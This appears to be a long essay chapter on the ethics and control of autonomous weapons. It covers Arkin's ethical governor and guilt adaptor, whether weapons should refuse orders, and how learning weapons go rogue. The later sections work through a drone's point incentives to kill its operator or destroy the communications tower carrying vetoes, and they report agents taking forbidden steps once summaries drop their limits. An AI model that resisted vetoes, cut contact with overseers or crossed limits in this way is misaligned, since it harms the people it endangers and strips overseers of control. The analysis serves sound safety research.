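The attack is lawful on the usual reading of the laws of war. Soldiers who have not surrendered and can still fight remain lawful targets even when they threaten no one, and the proportionality rule protects only civilians. Most people would still think it wrong to kill them, although someone might answer that ceasefires often collapse and these six soldiers could be fighting again next week.

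Now suppose the soldiers notice the drone and raise their hands, and the commander orders it to fire anyway. This order is unlawful.

| | Orders | Laws of war | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six soldiers at the stream | Fire | May fire | Hold fire |
| The same soldiers with their hands up | Fire | Must hold fire | Hold fire |

A drone that followed only orders would kill the soldiers in both cases. The law protects them only once they surrender. It mostly prohibits certain attacks, so a drone that followed only the law would have no reason to attack anything. In practice, a drone would get its goal from orders and its limits from the law, and it would fire on the men at the stream. Schieman (2024) argues more generally in *LAWS and the Law* that a soldier can follow the law and still act immorally, so soldiers should aspire to more than compliance.

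A drone that followed morality would spare the six men both times if it had learned the right morality. But it might also break the law for what seemed like a good reason. Suppose it is guarding a captured general who will probably order a massacre if his captors exchange him for other prisoners. A drone that weighed the lives at stake might kill him. Some people would approve, but the ban on killing prisoners can't protect prisoners if people may set it aside whenever the reasons seem good enough. An army would also need far more confidence in the drone's moral judgment than any existing test can give.

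People can sometimes deal with the gap between law and morality in advance. The commander could add a rule of engagement that forbids attacks in the last hour before the ceasefire on soldiers who are not threatening anyone. A person has then made the moral judgment, and the drone needs only a clock and some way to recognize a threat. This works for the cases someone has thought of.

### Whether a weapon should ever refuse

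Lin and colleagues describe a commander who orders a robot to attack a house where insurgents are hiding. The robot, whose sensors can see through walls, detects many children inside. Its rules require it to minimize civilian casualties, so it refuses. The order is legitimate as far as the commander knows, but the robot may have information she lacks.

There are good reasons not to let a robot refuse orders. An army depends on people carrying out legitimate orders, and Lin and colleagues worry that robots' refusals might encourage soldiers to refuse more often too, for better or worse. It is also unclear who would be responsible if the robot refused and the insurgents then left the house and killed someone. The robot's sensors could be wrong, and an enemy who learned what made it refuse could fake the signs.

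The case for refusal is strongest when the order is a crime. A massacre normally needs many soldiers, and any of them might refuse, warn the victims or report it. If the weapons always obey, one officer may be enough. Lin and colleagues argue that robots programmed never to violate the laws of war would be an improvement here, because armies train soldiers to follow all orders. Bellaby, by contrast, says that soldiers always have the option to refuse and that we expect them to use it when an order is unjustified.

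The usefulness of a weapon that can refuse orders depends on how often orders are unlawful. Suppose it refuses 95% of unlawful orders and, by mistake, 2% of lawful ones. If one order in 1,000 is unlawful, 10,000 orders include ten unlawful ones. The weapon refuses nine or ten of those and about 200 lawful orders, so roughly 95% of its refusals are mistakes. Officers would soon get used to overriding it. If one order in ten is unlawful, the weapon refuses 950 unlawful orders and 180 lawful ones of the same 10,000, so about 84% of its refusals are correct. But an army that gives so many unlawful orders is also the most likely to remove the weapon's ability to refuse.

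Even in the first army, preventing nine crimes might justify 200 delays, depending on how much harm the delays cause. If soldiers under fire are waiting for the drone's help, a mistaken refusal can get them killed.

A robot's refusal also doesn't have to be final. The robot at the house could hold fire and tell the commander about the children, and she might well cancel the attack. The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed a similar system, called a "responsibility advisor". According to Communications of the ACM, it would explain to the operator why the robot was refusing to attack, and two people would have to sign off before the robot could fire. Requiring a second person's approval protects against one angry or mistaken officer, but it does little if the whole command wants the attack.

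This kind of refusal can only stop a weapon from firing. It would not let the drone choose a different target or turn on its commander, so it requires far less trust than general moral independence. A reasonable rule would have the weapon refuse orders that clearly break the law, such as firing on the men with their hands up, and report any doubts about other orders. At the stream, it could point out that the ceasefire is ten minutes away and ask whether the order still stands.

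### Law as a stand-in for morality

Lin and colleagues see several advantages in having military robots obey the laws of war and the rules of engagement "as a proxy for a full-fledged morality". Engineers would not have to decide whether morality is relative to culture or whether any moral principle holds without exception. They would also avoid most of the dispute about how law relates to morality, because what is legal in war reasonably approximates what is moral.

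The law is also more widely accepted than any moral theory. Howard (2023), in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, notes that a health-care robot in Saudi Arabia might rightly learn different habits about touching and viewing unveiled patients from one in Europe. But Saudi Arabia and the United States have both ratified the main principles of the Geneva Conventions, so their weapons could follow the same standard even if their health-care robots could not.

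Legal rules are harder for a machine to follow than they look. Schieman contrasts them with computer commands, which specify an exact condition and an exact action, such as "if the value is 1, write 0", whereas many legal rules are more abstract. "Do not fire inside these coordinates" is close to a computer command, but "spare anyone who is surrendering" covers many situations that nobody has listed. People switch between the two kinds of rule so easily that they overlook how much they are doing.

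How much this matters depends on the weapon's job. Howard compares Brimstone, a British missile that can pick its own target within a set area, with an autonomous sentry at a checkpoint. Brimstone has to tell battle tanks from passenger vehicles, while the sentry has to judge people, who may be frightened, confused, surrendering or pretending. A weapon could follow the law well enough in one of these jobs and fail badly in the other.

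The rule of proportionality makes it hard to use the law as a stand-in for moral judgment, even when the machine perceives everything correctly. Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019), in *The Future of War*, quote a description of the rule as largely dependent on "subjective estimates of value". According to Lin and colleagues, a programmer would need to know, for example, whether an attack may kill as many civilians as fighters or only half as many. The programmer would also need to know whether it may kill one high-ranking fighter if five civilians will die too, or if it will cause $10 million in unnecessary damage. The law provides no numbers, so the programmer has to supply them, and doing so requires a moral judgment.

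The convoy rule shows how much power this gives people. If k, the weight of each civilian life, is fixed at 5, a target worth 10 justifies killing at most one civilian. If an officer rates the same target at 50, the rule permits nine deaths, even though nobody has changed k or broken into the software. Anyone who wants to check whether such a weapon follows the law therefore has to examine how officers value targets, as well as how the weapon weighs lives.

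Soldiers also make these judgments inconsistently, and lawyers can at least inspect a fixed number and object to it before the attack. But a soldier who is too willing to accept civilian deaths affects only their own attacks, while a badly chosen k would affect every weapon that used it.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology built the best-known attempt to put the law inside a weapon. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, call its central part the ethical governor, after the device that kept a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes actions and the weapons that carry them out. It doesn't look for targets. It checks each proposed attack in this order:

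1. The robot must have authorization to use lethal force. There must be a military need for the attack, and someone must have accepted responsibility for it.
2. The robot must have identified the target with enough certainty. If it has not, it can move to get a better look instead of shooting.
3. No prohibition may apply. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the target has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, the robot tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.
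4. At least one obligation must apply. Obligations come from the rules of engagement, so the robot may not attack merely because nothing forbids it.
5. The attack must be proportionate. The governor searches through the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with as little collateral damage as possible. If no combination is acceptable given the target's importance, the robot holds fire.

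Leaving out the first step, the whole check fits in one line of logic:

fire only if D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ P

D means the robot has identified the target well enough, each F is a prohibition, each O is an obligation, and P means the attack is proportionate. A single prohibition blocks an attack, however many obligations favor it.

Arkin and colleagues tested the governor in a simulated scenario loosely based on a real event. A drone on a mission to find and kill enemy forces discovers a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it is allowed to attack. The drone's controller proposes an attack, as it does for any enemy it has identified. But one of the governor's prohibitions covers targets near cultural landmarks, and the designers had classed the cemetery as one. The governor blocks the attack and reports the reason to the human commander.

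The drone spares the mourners, as many people would want, but the ground they are standing on is an odd reason to spare them. If they held the same funeral in an ordinary field, this prohibition would not apply. The drone's decision would then depend on the proportionality check, which an attack might pass if all the mourners were soldiers. The drone that spared hospitals because of their parking lots had a similar problem, but here engineers can see the problem by reading the rule. They can add a prohibition on attacking funerals, and later one on attacking weddings, but only after someone has thought of each case.

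At the stream, the governor would probably allow the attack. The soldiers are identifiable, no prohibition protects them, and the commander's order creates an obligation. The requirement of military need would stop the attack only if a person had told the drone that the coming ceasefire removed that need.

The design also assumes that robots will be able to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Arkin and colleagues concede that the technology of the time could not do this in most situations. As with the verified robots, a check that works correctly can still approve an unlawful attack if the robot has misidentified the people below it.

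### A guilt score that only rises

A second component, the ethical adaptor, changes the robot's behavior after something has gone wrong. It keeps a number called guilt, though Arkin and colleagues stress that the robot does not feel anything. The number goes up when people on the robot's own side criticize it, or when the robot finds that it caused much more damage than it predicted.

Leaving out two terms that play no part in the example below, each such attack adds

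guilt = a × (∞·f + 1·c + 50·x + 25·s)

Here f is the number of friendly casualties and c the number of civilian ones. The excess x is how far civilian casualties exceeded what the target's importance allowed, and s is the same measure for damage to civilian buildings. The factor a is 1 for a mission of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. (This a is unrelated to the military advantage in the convoy rule.) Arkin and colleagues chose all these numbers arbitrarily, to show how the mechanism works.

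In their simulation, a robot helicopter on a mission of medium importance carries guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun. It bombs an enemy unit and expects to harm no civilians. Troops nearby then discover that two civilians have died, and the helicopter detects that a civilian building is badly damaged. With x and s both equal to 1, its guilt becomes

0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75

That is above the limit for bombs, so the adaptor switches them off for the rest of the mission. The most destructive weapons have the lowest limits, so the adaptor disables them first. The helicopter attacks its next target with missiles and again causes civilian deaths it had not predicted. Its guilt level reaches the maximum of 100, and the adaptor switches off all its weapons. The helicopter can still fly reconnaissance, but it cannot fire again until an operator overrides the restriction or people review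 the mission.

The important feature is that guilt cannot fall during a mission unless an operator intervenes. If Aₜ is the set of attacks open to the robot at time t, then

Aₜ₊₁ ⊆ Aₜ

Every later set lies inside the earlier one, so the adaptor can remove an attack but never add one. Many other learners can add attacks. A drone rewarded for each destroyed target, for example, might gradually accept weaker evidence that someone was a fighter, because firing more often would earn it more reward. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin contrasts the adaptor with the more common idea of a machine that develops its own sense of right and wrong while in use. Such a machine could become stricter or more lenient, whereas the adaptor cannot loosen rules that were acceptable at takeoff.

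But the adaptor learns only from mistakes that somebody notices. Suppose a drone mistakes three shepherds for fighters, kills them and then inspects the scene with the same camera and software. It counts three dead fighters. Because it predicted no civilian casualties and found none, its guilt stays at zero and it keeps all its weapons. In the helicopter's case, troops on the ground found the two bodies, but armies often use drones where they have no troops to check.

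Any other learning on board can also defeat the restriction. If the drone's image network keeps changing in the field, it may class fewer and fewer people as civilians while the rule against attacking civilians stays unchanged. The drone would then be allowed to kill more people, even though its list of permitted attacks had not grown. To prevent this, engineers would have to freeze the network during missions, or allow only changes that made it less likely to class someone as a fighter.

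The numbers also reflect moral choices. One friendly casualty raises guilt to the maximum, whereas a civilian death within the limit that the target's importance allows adds at most one point. Guilt also depends heavily on the mission's importance. If a robot repeats an attack as bad as the helicopter's first one, the second attack disarms it on a mission of low or medium importance. On a mission of high importance, each attack adds only 38.5 points, so disarming the robot takes three. One might have expected the people in charge to take more care on important missions, when the pressure to attack is greatest.

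IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* objects that software of this kind starts working only after the weapon has committed an atrocity. That is true of the adaptor alone, but the governor is supposed to prevent the first mistake and the adaptor to prevent its repetition. Arkin and colleagues argue that a robot that can lay down its arms after an unexpected result is better than one that cannot. This seems right, but removing the larger weapons only limits the damage from the next mistake. It doesn't correct the cause, so a drone that mistakes shepherds for fighters will still do so when it has only a smaller gun.

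So it is fairly safe to let a weapon learn to restrict itself during a mission, though a needless restriction can endanger the soldiers who depend on the weapon. It is better to make other changes at base, where people can test the result. Arkin and colleagues planned for the review after a mission to produce new prohibitions, but they had not built that part. They also suggest a reward-based learner might one day set the adaptor's numbers. It would have to do so before the mission, because a learner that could adjust the numbers in the field could also raise the limits.

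### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Arkin doesn't expect robots to behave perfectly. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues that they could behave better than soldiers, and relies heavily on a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office about soldiers and Marines in Iraq:

| Finding | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
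| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Across both groups, about 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, by needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Well over a third said that torture should be allowed to save a comrade or to get important information, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat people as those with low levels. Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam veterans in which all the men who had been in heavy combat had seen atrocities or taken part in murdering noncombatants, as had a third of those in moderate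 combat and 8% of those in light combat.

Robots could avoid some of the causes. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure about a target. It doesn't need to have emotions that cloud its judgment, and it may have better sensors and combine information faster than a person can. Arkin thinks it could also avoid the habit of fitting new information to an existing belief, which may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. If robots served alongside soldiers and reported what they saw, the soldiers might also behave better.

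The survey is good evidence that many soldiers fall short of the law's ideals, but weaker evidence that robots would kill fewer civilians. Most of its questions concern attitudes, and the 10% covers breaking property and kicking people, which hardly apply to a drone. That figure also counts people who had ever done such things, while a comparison with robots would require the share of decisions to fire that were wrong.

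Another problem is that only some of the causes of atrocities Arkin lists, such as fear, frustration and revenge for dead friends, affect the person holding the weapon. Others start higher in the chain of command, including unclear orders, pressure to report a high body count, and a decision to punish a population. Even if such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence, as Arkin argues, the people who give the orders are capable of it, and a robot without anger can still carry out an angry officer's plan. Whether it does depends on its rules and on who can override them.

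Schieman instead argues that soldiers who break the law nearly always understand what it requires of them, while machines generally have not understood it. Language models can now explain the laws of war in detail, so the contrast is less clear than it was. But a model that explains a rule well may still not follow it, as with one of the models trained on the shipping charter.

### Killing without the right reasons

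In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) make two objections to autonomous weapons that would stand even if a robot made fewer mistakes than soldiers. The first is that nobody can reduce good moral judgment to rules for a computer to follow, because it takes sensitivity and imagination to see which considerations matter in a case. The second is that even a machine that always did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons.

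The first objection applies directly to the governor, with its lists of prohibitions and obligations. It has less force against a learner, since nobody writes out a learner's judgments as rules in advance. The second objection applies to both. To make it plausible, Purves and colleagues consider soldiers with the wrong motives. One is a racist who joins the army to kill people of a race he hates, but attacks only lawful targets. Another is a sociopath who follows every rule and cares about nobody. Most of us would be uneasy about sending either to war, even if we were sure they would never break the law. Autonomous weapons resemble the sociopath, and an army could order them in large numbers.

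Critics can reply that an artillery shell has no reasons either, and we judge the people who fire it. Purves and colleagues can answer that a shell does not choose its victims. When a machine chooses them, there may be nobody who decided, for good reasons, that a particular person should die. The commander has reasons for sending the drone into the valley, but may never know about the six soldiers at the stream.

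Another reply is that the soldiers at the stream would rather be spared by a machine that has no reasons than be killed by a person who has good ones. Purves and colleagues accept something like this, since they consider their objection serious but allow that it could be outweighed if weapons were morally much better than soldiers, for example because they made fewer mistakes. Their disagreement with Arkin is then about how much better the weapons would have to be.

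Part of our unease about the racist may also be practical, because we suspect that he will break the rules as soon as nobody is watching. A robot has no hatred to hide, but it can still break the rules when it meets a new kind of case, as with the funeral in the field. Testing can reduce that worry, but not the worry that no one should die by the choice of something that cannot care.

### Bellaby's dilemma

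Bellaby argues that a weapon will cause trouble whether or not it has real moral independence. The argument depends on a distinction between being *autonomous* and having *autonomy*. An autonomous weapon acts without supervision, but within a framework that people have set. A weapon with autonomy could examine its own principles, reject them and write new ones.

The first kind of weapon is not a full moral agent, so it cannot be blamed for the people it kills. The blame must fall on the programmers, commanders and politicians who put it on the battlefield, and most heavily on those at the top. But if the weapon learns, these people cannot foresee or control its individual decisions. Bellaby thinks they would have to accept punishment for unjustified killings as if they had done the killing themselves.

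The second kind of weapon might be able to take the blame, but no army could rely on it. It could question why human lives matter more than other things, or why the country that built it deserves its help. If engineers prevented it from asking such questions, it would lose its autonomy and become a weapon of the first kind.

The part about autonomy is persuasive, although human soldiers are a partial counterexample, since they have autonomy and armies have relied on them for thousands of years. But soldiers share a great deal with their commanders even before training, including families, a home country and a wish to survive. As Bellaby notes, a machine has no such ties unless somebody programs them in.

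Bellaby's argument about weapons without autonomy is less conclusive. Commanders already answer for soldiers whose individual choices they do not control, and Bellaby relies on that principle to assign blame. The principle is fair because a commander can train the soldiers, give them clear orders and decide where to send them. A commander could have similar control over a weapon with a frozen network, a small area of operation and a short mission. That control weakens as the area grows, the mission lengthens and the weapon learns more in the field. So the argument may work better as a reason to limit learning weapons than to rule them all out.

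It also doesn't rule out a weapon that can refuse to fire. A drone that won't fire on people with their hands up needs only a fixed prohibition and the ability to recognize surrender. It doesn't need to reflect on its deepest principles, and the people who wrote the prohibition remain responsible for it.

### Raising a virtuous weapon

Howard accepts the common criticism that no list of rules can cover every battlefield. Howard therefore favors keeping Arkin's rules and adding a neural network that learns habits of moral response from experience. This combination resembles the hybrid that Lin and colleagues preferred.

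Arkin objects that a network cannot give a moral justification for its choices or show the steps that led to them, and that its operators cannot reliably predict what it will do. Howard replies that people are somewhat unpredictable too, and that when asked to justify what they did, they often invent the reasons afterward. He asks why we should demand more of a robot. Researchers are also making progress on methods for explaining what networks do.

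The comparison with people is fair, but it is not enough to support Howard's conclusion. If people's explanations are often invented, a robot that learned to give similar ones would not help investigators find out why it bombed a clinic. Commanders also have long experience of how people fail. They know that exhausted, grieving troops are dangerous and can send them to rest. Nobody has comparable experience of how a trained network fails, and its mistakes may be unlike any a person would make.

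Howard also welcomes moral differences between robots, since people learn from one another's differences. Armed drones that had learned slightly different habits would also be less likely to share one fatal mistake. But whether a family survived could then depend on which drone flew over. Howard answers that the law supplies a common standard for weapons. The law settles how to treat hospitals and red crosses, but not what counts as proportionate.

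The hybrid would still depend heavily on its rules. Howard's best example is the American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. A drone built on Arkin's model would have stored the coordinates of protected sites and would not have fired on the hospital by itself, although a person could have overridden it. Somebody would have to load the right coordinates and the drone would have to determine its own position correctly, but it would need no moral learning.

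Howard would rely on testing for the learned part. States that have ratified an addition to the Geneva Conventions must already check whether a new weapon would be unlawful to use. Howard would add detailed standards for autonomous weapons and require the weapons to demonstrate their abilities in realistic trials. A state can avoid these reviews by calling a new weapon a modification of an old one, which is a known weakness. This matters more for a weapon that learns, because every round of retraining is a modification, and some rounds could change whom it attacks.

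Umbrello and colleagues go further than Howard, arguing that once weapons are good enough, only ethical ones should fight and people should leave the battlefield. Like Arkin, they expect such weapons to be free of the failings that lead soldiers to commit crimes. They call a weapon ethical if it follows the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and they deliberately do not address whether anyone can build one.

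Under that definition, the drone that kills the six soldiers at the stream is an ethical weapon. The definition also conflicts with a benefit that Umbrello and colleagues hope for. They suggest that autonomous weapons could replace nuclear ones as a deterrent, because a country could threaten to answer an attack with a swarm that would poison the enemy's streams and burn its farms. Poisoning a population's water is a war crime, so an ethical swarm would have to refuse the order. The threat would not deter an enemy that knew this, and a government that wanted the threat to work would have a reason to build weapons that obey.

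## How a weapon that learns could go rogue

A weapon goes rogue when it acts on goals that no one with authority over it intended, in a way those people have not approved or cannot stop. It doesn't need to be angry, conscious or wish to be free. The drone that learned to attack anyone with a rifle goes rogue when it kills a shepherd who is carrying one, even if it then flies home and lands on schedule, because nobody intended it to hunt people for carrying rifles.

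Other failures can look the same from the ground, but they have different causes and remedies. Lin and colleagues give an example of each:

- Malfunction: the machine breaks down. In October 2007, a semi-autonomous cannon malfunctioned in the South African army, killing nine of the army's own soldiers and wounding 14.
- Mistaken identification: the machine has the right goal but misclassifies what its sensors pick up. A girl chasing a ball runs toward a robot in a building that terrorists use, and the robot takes her for an attacker.
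- Enemy manipulation: an enemy captures a robot and reprograms it to attack its former owners. A person chose its new goals, so the remedy is better security.
- Principled refusal: the robot at the house full of children holds fire because its own army's rules tell it to.

Lin and colleagues also worry about an officer who takes over a weapon without authorization. The weapon would still be carrying out commands, so only the officer would have gone rogue.

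Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, describe three degrees of rogue behavior. A deviation does little harm and is easy to interrupt, a bounded loss of control does severe harm but is still easy to interrupt, and a strict loss of control does severe harm and is hard to interrupt. The drone with fuel for only twenty minutes could cause at most a bounded loss of control.

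### A proxy goal pursued past its purpose

Suppose an army wants to fly its planes safely over a valley, and engineers reward a drone for each enemy radar that goes silent. In simulated training, the drone happens to hit a power station, and six radars go silent at once. The reward strengthens whatever led to that result, so the drone learns to attack power stations. In the real valley, the station also supplies a hospital. The drone also hasn't learned to stop once the planes have gone home, because training rewarded it for silencing radars whether or not any planes needed protection.

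Systems that learn from rewards do find such shortcuts. In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga*, Paul Scharre, who helped develop the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons, describes a program that learned to play Tetris. It paused the game just before the last block fell, so it never lost.

A frozen drone is fully exposed to this problem. It earns no points in the field, but it repeats the kinds of behavior that earned points in training. Testers will find the habit only if their tests include a power station.

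### Goals that change in the field

Lin and colleagues use "rampancy" to mean an AI overwriting its own programming, or at least its most basic goals, such as following the laws of war. They want armies to do whatever it takes to avoid this. A rampant robot would be dangerous and would also take over moral responsibility that belongs to its commander. They propose building only robots that have a "slave morality" and cannot set their own goals. In 2008 they thought it would be quite some time before a robot could escape its programmed morality.

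A weapon's goals can also change gradually, because an order usually leaves the intermediate steps to whoever carries it out. Suppose a drone has orders to protect a convoy and begins by watching the road. It learns that the convoy is safer when the road is empty, so it starts to frighten off approaching vehicles, and later to destroy them. Each sub-goal serves the order, although nobody asked the drone to destroy vehicles. If it keeps destroying them after the convoy has arrived, their destruction has become a goal in its own right.

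A drone that learns could go rogue because the same neural network weights can produce both its goals and its tactics, so an update that improves the tactics may also change the goals. Häggström's argument that a machine would almost always keep its goal doesn't apply here, because it concerns a machine that deliberately compares goals, and a drone whose weights shift a little after every mission doesn't do that.

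Robots that learn can surprise people even when their goals stay the same. In 2002, a two-foot robot called Gaak was in an experiment at a Yorkshire science center where some robots hunted others. Left unsupervised for fifteen minutes, it moved along a barrier, went through a gap and crossed a parking lot to a motorway, where a driver almost hit it. Gaak could have found the gap just by following the barrier, without planning to escape.

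Gradual changes are also easy to miss. Suppose a drone must be 95% sure that someone is a fighter before it fires, and field learning lowers this threshold by 1% of its current value each week. After half a year, the threshold is

0.95 × 0.99²⁶ ≈ 0.73

A test that compared each week's drone with the previous week's would find almost no difference, but a comparison with the original drone would show a large one.

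A drone whose learning is frozen during a mission is safe from this kind of change while it flies. Retraining at base can still shift its goals from one version to the next, so testers need to compare every new version with the original. Arkin's rule that a weapon may only tighten its own restrictions during a mission, never loosen them, would also help.

### Limits that drop out of a long mission

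Even with freezing, an agent built on a language model can lose some of its instructions. The agent works from a running text that contains its instructions and a record of what it has done. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task other software replaces the older parts with a summary. The summary usually covers what the agent has done and still has to do, but it may leave out what the agent must not do.

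In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens then. They gave five models simulated office and computing tasks across 1,800 runs. No user gave malicious instructions, and every task had a permitted way to finish. In one task, an agent prepared to return a faulty online service to an earlier version but had to wait for a manager's approval before making the change.

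The researchers varied whether the agent's text still contained its limits and whether the software made a forbidden step possible. In the first six kinds of task, agents took a forbidden step in these shares of runs:

| | Forbidden step possible | Forbidden step impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Limits still in the text | 9% | 0% |
| Limits left out | 55% | 0% |

They then tried ten more kinds of task, all under pressure to finish. The rate was 62% when the text left out the limits and 0% when it kept them. Summarizing did no harm by itself, since in four of these tasks agents took a forbidden step in 87% of runs when their summary left out the limits, but never when it kept them. Pressure mattered much less, raising the overall rate in the first six kinds of task only from 14.5% to 17.7%.

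Ying and colleagues removed the limits on purpose, so their figures don't show how often ordinary summaries leave them out. The 9% is also a reason not to rely on instructions alone, because those agents still had their limits in the text.

Suppose a language model directs a drone on a twelve-hour patrol. Its orders are to destroy missile launchers, ask before each attack and stay away from a clinic. After nine hours, the model's summary of the patrol records that the drone has destroyed two launchers, found a third and has one missile left. The summary includes the aim of the mission but omits the conditions, so the model has lost them, although its weights have not changed since takeoff. If the drone fires at the third launcher without asking, it has gone rogue, even though its commander wanted launchers destroyed.

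The right-hand column of the table suggests a remedy, since no agent crossed a limit when the software made that impossible. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that this works because a model only produces output, and another program turns that output into action. Whether people can halt the system therefore depends partly on what that program may do and who controls its permissions. Engineers could keep a drone's missile locked until an operator approves, whatever the model's summary contains.

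### Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that killed its operator. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but the operator had the final say and sometimes told it not to attack. The drone killed the operator because the operator was keeping it from earning points. After the trainers taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

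No such simulation took place. According to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, Hamilton later told the Royal Aeronautical Society, the conference's host, that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had not tested any weaponized AI in this way, real or simulated, and an Air Force spokesperson also denied any such test. Hamilton still thought the outcome was plausible and said nobody needed to run the experiment to realize this. The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved, but its incentives are worth working out. An incentive here is a difference in points, which training can turn into a tendency without the drone feeling any resentment.

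Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes three of them. The drone's score depends on what it does and on what its trainers penalize:

| What the drone does | Points |
|---|---|
| Obeys the three vetoes | 70 |
| Kills the operator and attacks all ten sites, with no penalty | 100 |
| Does the same, with a penalty of 50 for killing the operator | 50 |
| Destroys the tower and attacks all ten sites, with a penalty only for killing the operator | 100 |

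Getting rid of the vetoes is worth 30 points, so a penalty deters the drone only if it exceeds 30 and applies to every way of getting rid of them. The trainers in the story penalized attacks on the operator but not on the tower. If they had penalized those too, they would still have missed the antenna on the drone itself.

The required penalty also grows with the number of vetoes. If the operator vetoes v sites, ignoring her gains the weapon 10v points. A penalty of 50 is enough for four vetoes but not for six, so it would fail on the missions where the operator objected most.

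The War Zone asked why anyone would deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of making such an attack impossible. In Hamilton's story, the drone could apparently attack whenever no veto reached it. One way to protect the operator is to keep the missiles locked until she approves each site. A drone that killed her before she had approved anything would then score zero, and one that waited would score 70.

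With this design, an enemy can keep the drone from firing by jamming its radio. Lin and colleagues have a similar concern that an enemy might learn to use a robot's "kill switch," which shuts it down. Armies therefore have a reason to prefer weapons that keep attacking when they lose contact, but those are the weapons that can benefit from losing contact.

This incentive can also affect a frozen drone. If it learned in a simulator to destroy the tower for more points, it will keep that habit in the field. It cannot learn from real missions that vetoes reduce its score, but a frozen language model might work this out from its instructions.

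### Paying the drone to stand down

Trainers could remove the incentive by paying the drone for obeying. Suppose it earns 10 points for each site it leaves alone because of a veto. With three vetoes, obeying earns 70 + 30 = 100 points, the same as attacking everything. With v vetoes, it earns

10(10 − v) + 10v = 100

The drone now gains nothing by killing the operator, however often she objects. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced this idea with a scene in which someone keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An ordinary AI would have a reason to take control of the explosives or the person, so Armstrong looked for a way to make it indifferent to being destroyed.

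Rewarding the drone equally whether or not it has radio contact removes its incentive to attack the tower, but gives it no incentive to keep the tower working or to stay in contact. Suppose the drone has to fly around a hill to stay in contact, and the extra fuel lowers its score by one point. It would score 99 points by taking the detour and 100 by flying straight on and losing contact, so training would favor flying straight on.

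The reward for a veto also has to be exact. If the trainers gave 12 points for each veto, three vetoes would bring the total to 106, and the drone would score higher the more often its operator stopped it. It might learn to aim at clinics because that reliably provokes a veto. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) discusses a related danger, that an AI whose goal is to be shut down might manipulate people into shutting it down, though it argues the problem is not so serious. For a weapon it could be very serious, because the easiest way to make an operator intervene is to threaten someone.

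Even exact compensation does not fix the drone's other faults. If the drone mistakes ambulances for missile launchers, it will still attack an ambulance whenever the operator fails to veto the strike.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. The philosopher Thornley describes the engineering problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Equal reward aims at the second requirement, but the drone may still lose contact as a side effect, as in the detour example. *Corrigibility* found that none of the proposals it examined met all its requirements, including that any new systems the agent creates must also shut down.

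### Two proofs about interruption

A machine that learns might learn to avoid interruptions even if its reward is otherwise correct. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then people have to shut the robot down and carry it in. In a simplified calculation, this lowers the average reward for the outside job to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owners consider the outside job more important. A drone that operators often call back from one valley could similarly learn to avoid that valley, or to avoid the calls.

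Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if it comes to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They show that this can depend on a small detail of the learning method. Many methods keep an estimate Q of how much reward will follow from taking an action in a situation. After each step, the method called Q-learning moves its estimate toward

r + γ · max Q(s′, a)

and the method called Sarsa moves its estimate toward

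r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action a available in the new situation, whatever the robot does next. Sarsa uses the action a′ that the robot actually takes. When an operator forces the robot to stop, stopping becomes a′, so interruptions affect Sarsa's estimates but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, and that Sarsa is too if it uses the action the robot would have chosen by itself.

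These proofs assume that the designers have written a correct reward, which Hamilton's imaginary trainers failed to do. They also assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and a robot that keeps trying every action in all of them. A drone that has exploded cannot return to an earlier situation, and no army would let a drone try every action. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether all learning methods can easily be made safe to interrupt, including those that adjust behavior directly instead of estimating rewards.

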